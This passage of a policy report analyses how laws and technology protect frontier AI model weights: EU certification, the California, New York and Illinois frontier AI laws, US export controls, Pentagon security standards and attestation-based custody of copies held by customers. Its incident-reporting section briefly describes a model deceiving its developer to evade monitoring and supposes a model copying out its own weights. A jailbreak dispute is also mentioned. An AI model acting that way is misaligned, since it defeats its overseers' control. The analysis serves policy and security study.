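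EU certification schemes are also slow to develop. The Commission asked ENISA for the first one, covering security products such as smart cards, in 2019 and adopted the scheme in January 2024. At that speed, a scheme requested today would be adopted in 2031. An assessment could also go out of date quickly, because a developer may open a new cluster a month later.

These approaches can be combined. The EU's certification law already distinguishes its levels partly by the attackers they are meant to resist. The "high" level is meant for attackers with significant skills and resources, and it includes tests by skilled attackers. ENISA could name the attacker at the start of its guidance, list default controls under each requirement and let providers replace a control if testing showed that the alternative worked. Certification would suit the parts of a provider's security that change slowly,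 such as buildings and the devices that hold encryption keys.

ENISA could publish guidance on model weights without waiting for the certificates. It published its NIS2 guidance about eight months after the Commission adopted the regulation which that guidance explains. The first edition on weights could cover the registry, copying alerts and two-person approval, since these need no new technology. Confidential computing could be added in a later edition.

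## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the closest American counterparts to Article 55 are state laws. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois delays its most demanding duties until 2028. The three laws share most of their wording, including a short clause on model weights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, because the leading developers operate in all three states.

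### How one text spread to three states

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, then wrote SB 53. A July 2025 draft still required annual audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the version Newsom signed that September did not.

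New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a rewrite that copied SB 53 almost word for word, and legislators negotiated a few stronger provisions back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The amended text became law in March 2026. Illinois enacted its law on 6 July and restored the audit requirement that California had dropped, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

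### Who has to comply

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes operations the developer later uses for fine-tuning and other major changes. A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

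The clause on weights applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up with $50 million in sales that trains a frontier model doesn't have to describe how it protects the weights. It does have to report serious incidents, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers. A bank that fine-tunes a licensed model is probably outside the laws, because they cover the companies that do the large-scale training.

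### A duty to describe and follow one's own practices

Each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework covering ten topics, such as how it sets danger thresholds and responds to incidents. The seventh topic is how the developer uses cybersecurity to protect "unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer" by anyone inside or outside the company. The clause therefore covers both sabotage and theft, whether by employees or outside hackers.

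The words that introduce the list determine how much the clause requires. In AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" each topic. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315, has the same wording. New York's amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), instead requires a framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" the topics.

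None of these texts specifies which attackers a developer must be able to stop or which controls it must use. California's legislators knew this when they passed SB 53. A September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer can comply whether it defends its weights against foreign intelligence services or only against amateurs, provided it describes its practices and follows them.

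Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* interprets the Illinois law as requiring developers to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. This is correct in that developers must have some practices and carry them out, but they choose what those practices are.

The duty to comply with the framework gives the clause some force. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that two people will approve every export of weights. If one engineer exports weights without those approvals, the developer has broken the law even if nobody steals anything. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of this kind of violation for releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber risk. The allegation was about safeguards against a model misbehaving,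 but the same reasoning would apply to a broken promise about weights.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can easily break a promise of two-person approval, but a breach of "appropriate controls" would be very hard to prove. The laws limit this problem by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about compliance, and by requiring a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The second rule might have required Anthropic to justify its May 2025 change to ASL-3, which excluded more insiders from the threats the standard covers. But Anthropic called that change minor, and the laws don't define "material".

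*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends setting no required level of security on the ground that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose evidence and allows the government to check their claims. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and another the California agency that receives incident reports. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

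ARI's objection is especially strong for weights, because outsiders can't see who can copy a checkpoint. The developer may also redact its framework to protect its cybersecurity, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions where it safely can. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### Which weights are "unreleased"?

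None of the three laws defines "unreleased", and no court appears to have interpreted it yet. The word could describe the model, in which case the clause stops applying when the developer launches the product, or the weights, in which case it applies until the developer releases the weights themselves.

| Copy | If "unreleased" describes the model | If it describes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint of a model still in development | Covered | Covered |
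| Copy lent to an outside evaluator | Covered | Covered |
| Weights served only through an interface | Not covered | Covered |
| Weights licensed to one customer | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Weights anyone can download | Not covered | Not covered |

The narrower reading has some support in the text. By the time it deploys a model, a developer must publish a transparency report giving "the release date of the frontier model". Here "release" seems to mean launch, even if users can only access the model through an interface.

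The broader reading is more convincing. The laws define "model weight" as a separate term, so "unreleased model weights" most naturally means weights that the developer has not released. They also define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, so the drafters could have written "undeployed" if they had meant that. A chatbot's users receive its answers but not its weights, and a thief gains about as much from stealing those weights the day after launch as the day before. California's legislature also instructed courts to interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes.

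It is harder to say whether weights licensed to one customer have been released, but the better view is that they remain unreleased until the public can get them. If a single private licence counted as a release, a developer could end its duty for every copy, including those in its own data centre, by licensing one. A lawyer could still argue that the developer has released the weights to that customer, because it has clearly deployed the model and has handed over the file.

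Even then, the customer has no duty under the clause, and the developer only has to describe its own practices. Those practices might include inspecting the customer's servers, or they might not cover the weights after the customer receives them. Mistral's early-access customer could have leaked the miqu model without either company violating a law like this.

In all three laws, the definition of "deploy" excludes copies meant mainly for developing or evaluating a model, and Illinois also excludes copies meant for "researching" it. If a developer distributed a frontier model to academics the way Meta distributed LLaMA, the weights would count as unreleased in Illinois on either reading, at least until someone leaked them.

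A developer can avoid the uncertainty by stating in its framework that its practices cover all weights the public can't download. The EU's Code is clearer on this point, because its security commitment explicitly lasts until the provider publishes or deletes the weights.

### The Illinois audit

From 1 January 2028, Illinois requires a large developer to hire a third party every year for an "independent audit of compliance" with the section of the law that contains the framework rules. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that date has 90 days before the duty begins. Neither California nor New York requires an audit.

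The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models". The law doesn't mention expertise in computer security, so a firm good at testing models for dangerous abilities could qualify without knowing how to audit a data centre. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects a shortage of qualified auditors at first, because traditional auditors may lack knowledge of AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience.

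The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. It is unclear whether an auditor's regular income from other work for the developer counts as a financial interest.

The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The law doesn't specify whether "materials" include access to the machines that hold the weights, and it gives the auditor no explicit right to test security by trying to steal them.

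The report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the people who carried out the audit, and any conflicts of interest
- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed

The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it. The developer must keep the unredacted version for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until 2029.

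The audit tests security only as far as the developer has promised it in its framework. If the framework requires two-person approval for every export, the auditor can read the approval records and ask an engineer to try exporting a dummy file without a second person's approval. If it requires only "appropriate" controls, almost any arrangement passes. If the developer promises to stop a crime syndicate, the auditor has to judge whether it could, which is difficult without a staged attack. A developer that makes ambitious promises therefore faces a harder audit than one that makes vague promises, and a clean report doesn't show that the weights are safe.

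The audit is still an improvement on SB 53. It addresses part of ARI's objection, because someone outside the company will compare the framework with what the staff do. The assessment of internal controls could also reveal that nobody is responsible for the security of weights. However, the audit covers only the section on frameworks. The duty to report incidents is in a separate section, so an auditor need not check whether the developer has reported every incident it should have.

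### Penalties

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| First violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |
| Later violations | Up to $1 million each | Up to $3 million each | Up to $3 million each |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

A large developer can incur these penalties by failing to publish a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. In Illinois, it can also incur them by failing to hire an auditor. It does not incur them for having weak security or losing model weights unless it had promised better security.

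The penalties are small for the companies concerned. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015 per cent of that revenue, while the EU's maximum is 3 per cent. The laws don't explain how to count violations, so an attorney general might treat 50 unapproved exports as 50 violations. Developers may worry less about the penalty than about bad publicity or evidence that a victim could use in a lawsuit under another law.

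### A theft in which nobody is hurt

Suppose an intruder copies a frontier model's weights from the developer's cloud partner on 1 March 2027, and the partner tells the developer on 8 March. The stolen copy has no known use, and nobody is hurt.

A report is due only if the theft is a "critical safety incident". The three laws define this term identically, with four categories:

1. **Access to weights.** The definition includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The theft has injured nobody, so it doesn't count.
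2. **Catastrophic harm.** This means harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The laws count intangible property, and a leading model might be worth more than that. But the damage must come from something the model does, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, and here a person stole the file.
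3. **Loss of control.** This also requires death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception by the model.** The model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The model had no part in this theft.

The developer therefore doesn't have to report the theft in any of the three states. If it has signed the EU's Code, it must send the AI Office a first report within five days.

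Now suppose that a criminal uses the stolen model to make a poison, which injures one person in September. The police tell the developer at noon on 1 October. The theft has now resulted in bodily injury, so the developer has to report it:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report due after the theft alone | None | None | None |
| Deadline after an injury | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
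| Last date in this example | 16 October | 4 October | 4 October |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

Even the faster states would hear about the theft 210 days after the developer did. They might never hear about it, because the developer may not learn that the criminal used the stolen copy.

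Each law also requires a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft of weights by a person becomes a critical safety incident only after someone has been hurt. So a developer that learns a terrorist group has its weights and is planning an attack has no duty under this rule to warn anyone before the first injury.

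A theft by the model itself might be reportable sooner. If a model deceived its developer to copy out its own weights, the fourth category could apply even if no one was injured. The duty to report would then depend on who copied the weights, even if the same criminal ended up with them.

The attorney general might still learn of the theft from an employee. California and Illinois protect staff responsible for managing these risks if they reasonably believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. New York's law has no such protection. If the developer's framework promised strict controls at cloud partners and this partner lacked them, the state could seek a penalty for the broken promise.

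### What New York removed

New York's original bill would have covered the theft much better. As Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains, the bill's definition of a safety incident included "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights". The incident had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt first. A developer could have argued that a particular theft didn't increase the risk, though that would be hard to defend for a model that can break into hardened networks. The 2026 amendment replaced this definition with California's.

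The Hugging Face breach showed that the shared definition is narrow. Jonathan Snow, a California emergency official, told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for his agency added that the law isn't meant to require a report of every security breach involving an AI company.

That is a reasonable limit, but thefts of frontier weights are rare and serious, so requiring a report of each one would add little to the agency's workload. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that developers should report model theft even when it has caused no harm. They point out that a government needs the report to work out how dangerous an incident is, so the law shouldn't require proof of danger first.

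New York may be able to require notice of any theft of weights without a new law. Its enforcement office can adopt rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that promote safety and transparency. However, a developer might argue in court that a rule can't extend a reporting duty the legislature deliberately limited to cases of injury.

*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (The Next Web) reports that OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on wider incident reporting, mandatory independent verification and auditors embedded in companies, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). The state published the recommendations on 18 November. Moses notes that Californian bills usually take effect the following January, so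 a new reporting duty could take more than a year to take effect unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat it as urgent.

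## US federal rules: export controls and defence procurement

The federal government could use export licences and purchase contracts to require more of developers than the state laws do. The Commerce Department wrote detailed security conditions for model weights into an export rule in January 2025, then withdrew the rule before anyone had to follow it. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys.

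### What the AI Diffusion Rule controlled

A week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule limited exports of advanced AI chips, but it also added a control on the weights of closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold the three state laws use.

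A company would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, move them between foreign countries, or transfer them to someone else within a foreign country. The control also covered weights trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US export rules.

The Bureau argued that a single diversion of a leading model's weights could be disastrous, because a terrorist group that obtained them might keep the model's full capabilities permanently. It did not apply the controls to weaker models because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign companies offered similar models.

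An exception with security conditions would have let companies based in the United States or 18 listed partners, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, receive weights without a licence. The Bureau would normally have refused licences for companies based anywhere else. The exception would not have allowed anyone to store weights in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

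The rule put no new restrictions on using a model remotely. For example, a Brazilian company could have kept sending questions to a model even if it had little chance of receiving the weights.

### The exclusion of open weights

The control did not apply to published weights. The Bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that publication did more good than harm for now. Small research groups and companies could use open models, including to study safety and build defences. Others could also fine-tune these models freely if the extra training stayed within a limit, which was never lower than 2 × 10^25 operations.

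Much like the EU's Code, the rule also exempted closed models that open ones had caught up with, but it measured this by the computing power used in training. Suppose it takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model that matches the best open one on common benchmarks. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would then be exempt, even if better methods had made it more capable than the open one. The EU's Code avoids this problem by comparing capabilities directly. Under the US rule, a company in doubt could ask the Bureau for a ruling.

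*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made the control "largely symbolic". A developer that couldn't get a licence to send weights to one foreign data centre could lawfully have published them for anyone to download. This is inconsistent, but a company that sells access to a closed model has a strong commercial reason not to publish its weights, so the rule could still have protected weights that developers wanted to keep private.

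### Security conditions for data centres abroad

The regulatory text, archived as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), gave data centres until 15 January 2026 to meet the conditions for holding controlled weights. The main ones were:

- **Certified controls.** The data centre must meet the standard of FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security tier for cloud services that hold unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor must attest to this every year.
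- **Dedicated machines.** The weights must be on devices that no other organisation uses.
- **Output limits.** The operator must work out how much data each interface to the weights legitimately needs to send, monitor the flow and block anything faster.
- **Staff vetting.** The operator must exclude people who have worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of China or the other embargoed countries. It must also run a programme to detect insider threats.
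- **Guarded buildings.** The server area must have no windows, and the site needs either a constant guard patrol or intrusion sensors with a 15-minute response.

Any interface fast enough to leak the weights within six months could offer only a narrow, reviewed set of functions, such as answering queries. For a one-terabyte file, that speed is about 0.5 megabits per second. A busy chatbot would exceed it, so its operator could answer users' queries but not give them general access to the machines over the same connection.

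These conditions were stricter than the EU's Code in some respects. Every operator had to undergo the outside assessment, and an auditor could check compliance against the six-month figure. But the Bureau, like the Frontier Model Forum, did not specify which attackers its conditions should stop.

The text was also inconsistent about where the conditions applied. The licence exception seemed to require them at every foreign site that received weights, while the storage rule for data centre operators approved by the Bureau applied them only to sites outside the listed partners. Weights that never left the United States generally fell outside the export control, even if a company protected them poorly.

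### Why the government withdrew the rule

Companies had to start complying with the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The Bureau's entry on the federal regulatory agenda is headed "Rescinding" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). As of June 2026, nothing appeared to have put model weights back on the control list.

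The administration complained that the rule had "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. Industry objected mainly to the chip limits. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and the cloud company Oracle argued that the limits would push foreign customers towards Chinese suppliers.

Allies objected to the list of favoured partners, which included only ten of the EU's 27 members and left out countries such as Poland and Portugal. The European Commission complained publicly about this split, and the Bureau itself argued in May 2025 that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

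The original text already addressed some of these objections. Small chip orders needed no licence, and data centre operators in less favoured countries could earn a larger chip allowance by proving their security. The Bureau also argued that releasing weights in stages would give governments time to understand each generation of models before it spread.

This answers the worry about lost business better than the complaint about status, since the Bureau would probably still have refused to let a Polish company receive weights that a German one could. Neither objection counts against the security conditions for weights, which the Bureau could have kept without the chip quotas.

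### June 2026: a control on access

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about two models it had just released, Mythos and Fable. Such a letter tells a specific company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any export of the models, including to its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

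The dispute was about what users could make the models do, not about theft of the weights. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, and argues that it was too minor to justify a recall. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable.

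On 26 June the department lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. It had evaluated "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). "Diversion" could include stolen weights, but the reported passages set no conditions on how Anthropic stores its weights. A 30 June letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), removed the requirement altogether.

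The June order affected who could handle the weights inside Anthropic. Harvard Law Review notes that a foreign employee who works directly with the weights probably receives controlled technology. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government. The Diffusion Rule had avoided this by exempting permanent employees of companies based in the United States or the listed partners. Restricting access by nationality is also a crude defence against insider threats, because it excludes trusted foreign engineers but not Americans who take bribes.

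Remote use of a model is much less clearly an export. The law covers the "release" of technology, and the Bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Harvard Law Review points out that users never see the weights or the code. The department could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which needs only the model's answers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such access.

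Lawfare reported in October 2026 that an executive order of the same month calls for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaims any licensing requirement. Those terms do not oblige a developer to protect its weights. If early access ever meant giving the government a copy of the weights, the government's own security would matter too. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

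### The Pentagon's instructions

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1513 requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI that the department acquires (US Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The section defines this AI to include "numerical parameters (including model weights)", source code, training data and methods. A developer that sells the Pentagon access to a model may therefore have to protect the weights in its own data centre, even if it never hands over a copy.

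The framework must cover the "unintended exposure or theft" of AI systems and scale its requirements to the national security risk of the technology being stolen or tampered with. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of "national security systems", which are government computers used for intelligence, military command and similar work. This is closer to RAND's upper security levels than to SL3.

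The framework must address supplier risks such as counterfeit parts and data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in training data. The requirements will apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts the AI under a Pentagon contract, so they can also cover a developer's cloud partner. The clause on insider threats mentions only the department's own workforce. The framework could still cover contractors' staff because its list of topics is not exhaustive, but the omission is odd because a contractor's engineers are more likely to be able to copy the weights.

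Congress told the Pentagon to build on existing standards as far as possible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* describes CMMC as an assessment model, finalised in autumn 2025, for contractors that handle certain categories of regulated data. Using it spares contractors a separate system and gives the Pentagon a way to check their claims. But CMMC protects government information that contractors hold, and the weights usually belong to the contractor, so assessors would have to examine training clusters that may contain no government data.

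The Pentagon must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Contractors could cite this requirement to resist measures like those in SL4.

The act requires a progress update to Congress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026, but sets no deadline for the framework itself. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. Section 1513 creates no new duties for contractors until the Pentagon writes the framework into its contracting rules. A companion provision, US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), required a Pentagon policy on AI security within the same 180 days and a report on threats by 31 August 2026.

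### Licence or contract

| | Export licence | Purchase contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who must meet the security conditions | Whoever receives the weights abroad | Whoever wants the sale, including hosts |
| What the government can withhold | Permission to send the weights | Its money |
| Which companies escape | Those that keep their weights in the country | Those that don't sell to the Pentagon |

If an American developer kept its best model in Texas and a second copy in a data centre it owns in Brazil, conditions like those in the Diffusion Rule would apply only to the Brazilian copy. A Pentagon contract for that model could cover both copies. The developer's next model, still in training in Texas, would probably not be covered by either the conditions or the contract.

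It is uncertain how many copies of model weights an export licence would affect. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* argues that the weights of hosted models never leave US territory, but the Bureau of Industry and Security expected in 2025 that developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

Export controls can take effect within hours, as Anthropic found. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the Bureau told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the June order and that the law required no such review. The department could use the same kind of letter to stop a company from sending weights to a particular foreign site. Export law fits the transfer of weights better than it fits access to a model. However, such a letter can be arbitrary, whereas a contract gives companies notice of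 their obligations.

The Pentagon can use contracts to influence only companies that want its business and are acceptable to it as suppliers. It has blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, so section 1513 is unlikely to improve the security of Anthropic's weights while that designation lasts. The Next Web reported that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026.

### Are weights speech?

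A licence requirement for weights could also conflict with the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people get permission before they publish. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats it as unclear whether weights are speech.

The argument that model weights are protected speech starts from a comparison with computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Researchers publish weights, as they publish code, so that others can study and build on their work. Export law already exempts published technology, and Harvard Law Review connects this exemption with First Amendment values.

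The opposing argument is that people write and read source code, whereas a training program sets the weights and nobody can read them as a message. On this view, weights are more like a machine part, and restricting them because of what they can do does not suppress an idea. The court in *Junger* also accepted that code's function is relevant to the government's interest in regulating it.

Vagle proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights count as speech. Courts have usually expected licensing systems that affect speech to have clear standards, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. The June letter, which Rozenshtein calls "standardless", would have been a poor model.

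The objection is weak against a duty to guard weights that a developer chooses to keep private, because the developer remains free to publish them. The Diffusion Rule explicitly did not restrict intentional publication, and Pentagon contractors agree to their duties. The objection is much stronger against requiring a licence to publish open weights. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once weights are public. To prevent that, the government would have to require permission before publication, the kind of restriction courts are most reluctant to allow.

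## Weight copies held by customers: custody, attestation and audit

An export licence or a Pentagon contract can set conditions for weights that leave the developer's premises, but someone has to enforce those conditions on machines the developer doesn't control. LLaMA and Mistral's miqu model both appear to have leaked from copies held outside the developer. A provider could refuse to send out copies, but it would lose customers who can't or won't send their data to an outside service. VAST Data (2026), which sells confidential computing software, describes a stalemate in which neither the customer nor the provider will send its data or model to the other, and both worry about whoever runs the machines that would hold them.

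### Who can read the weights

The safest arrangement for the weights is fine-tuning through the provider's interface. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a version of the model on them, and the customer uses that version remotely without receiving the weights. OpenAI began selling this service for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. But the customer has to hand over its examples and can't inspect the resulting model. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models under cryptographic control, describes a dilemma between offering models through an interface, which sacrifices transparency and local use, and distributing them openly, which sacrifices revenue and control.

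A provider can also have a cloud partner host the model. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells Model Vault, which gives each customer its own instance. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere has added confidential computing, so that neither Cohere nor the cloud company can see the customer's data. This should also keep the cloud company's administrators from accessing the weights. But according to *CloakLM*, most models in 2026 ran without confidential computing, which adds roughly 10 to 20 per cent to response times.

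A sealed appliance is a server on the customer's premises that runs the model without letting the customer read its weights. Google offers Gemini in this form. According to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was due in 2025 to become the first closed frontier model available on customers' own premises, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer this for their latest models.

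Google Cloud says that customers who want the version that stays connected to Google must buy a Dell server in an exact configuration, install it, and give Google the server's identification numbers before ordering the model. The model then runs in confidential virtual machines. Google Cloud also sells an air-gapped version, which has no link to outside networks. Cirrascale, a smaller cloud company, supplies both versions. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, says in *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* that the hardware belongs to Cirrascale or the customer and is "completely outside of Google".

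The last arrangement is a plain licensed copy, a file that the customer can read and is trusted not to share. Under the licence for Stability AI's downloadable models, for example, the company keeps ownership of the weights and grants only a limited right to use them, according to ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms. The limit is purely legal, since nothing in the file stops a customer's employee from copying it.

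| Arrangement | Who can read the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning through the provider's interface | The provider's authorised staff | OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Hosting by a cloud partner | The provider and, without confidential computing, the partner's administrators | Cohere's Model Vault, with confidential computing |
| Sealed appliance | The provider; the customer only by defeating the hardware's protection | Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud |
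| Plain licensed copy | Any of the customer's staff with access to the file or the running machine | Stability AI's licensed models |

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer that had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Researchers at three American nuclear weapons laboratories share the machine. This prominent case is hard to place in the table because Los Alamos did not say whether its administrators can read the weights. If they can, o3's security there depends on the guards, staff clearances and isolated network that the laboratory already uses to protect its own secrets. Few commercial customers have comparable protections.

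### How a sealed copy works

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published a draft open standard for sealed copies, called the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes its intended users as developers whose customers insist on running a model on infrastructure they control. Confidential computing usually protects a customer's data from whoever runs the model. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said the new standard "protects the model from the customer". Siddique explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*:

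1. The provider encrypts the weights and writes a manifest, a file that identifies them and lists the software and hardware allowed to decrypt them. The provider and a custodian, the organisation that runs the key-release service, both sign the manifest.
2. The customer loads the encrypted package onto its server and starts the approved software in a hardware-protected area. The weights are still unreadable.
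3. The software asks the key-release service, or broker, for a challenge that works only once, so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
4. The processor produces an attestation, as does the AI chip if the manifest requires it. This signed statement contains the challenge, a temporary encryption key and a measurement of the software, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
5. The broker checks the signatures, the age of the statement, whether anyone has revoked the hardware's certificate, and whether the measurement is on the approved list. If any check fails, the broker withholds the key to the weights.
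6. If every check passes, the broker encrypts the weights' key with the temporary key. Only the protected area that produced the statement can open it, so an intruder who passes on someone else's valid statement gains nothing.
7. The server decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering queries. The broker can log the time, the device and its decision.
8. The server has to renew its permission at fixed intervals. If the permission lapses, the server must stop and wipe the key.

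The renewal interval in the last step is a compromise. If the server renews once a day, a provider that discovers a theft may wait up to a day for the model to stop. With hourly renewal, the provider waits at most an hour, but a network fault lasting just over an hour can interrupt the customer's service.

Air-gapped servers are harder to manage because they can't contact a broker outside the building. Either the custodian has to run a broker inside the isolated network, or someone has to carry the messages across on a drive. A broker inside the customer's building is within reach of the customer's staff. Expiry also requires the server to have a clock that the customer can't set back.

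### The limits of the demonstration

Siddique demonstrated the broker with a small public example. The broker released the key when the software had the approved measurement. When Siddique changed the measurement, the broker withheld the key and reported the reason. But the attestation was synthetic, generated by ordinary software rather than signed by a real chip. The key was a placeholder, and there were no model weights. The example shows that the broker's logic can tell an approved program from an unapproved one, but not that any hardware can protect a secret.

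OPAQUE's test suite has the same weakness. All 91 checks pass, but they use synthetic certificates and do not verify AI chips' signatures. Siddique describes the suite as a self-test, not an independent certification.

OPAQUE also reports running the exchange on a real Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. This is better evidence that the parts work together, but it doesn't test the exchange against a customer who owns the server and wants the weights, because neither cloud company was trying to break into its own machines.

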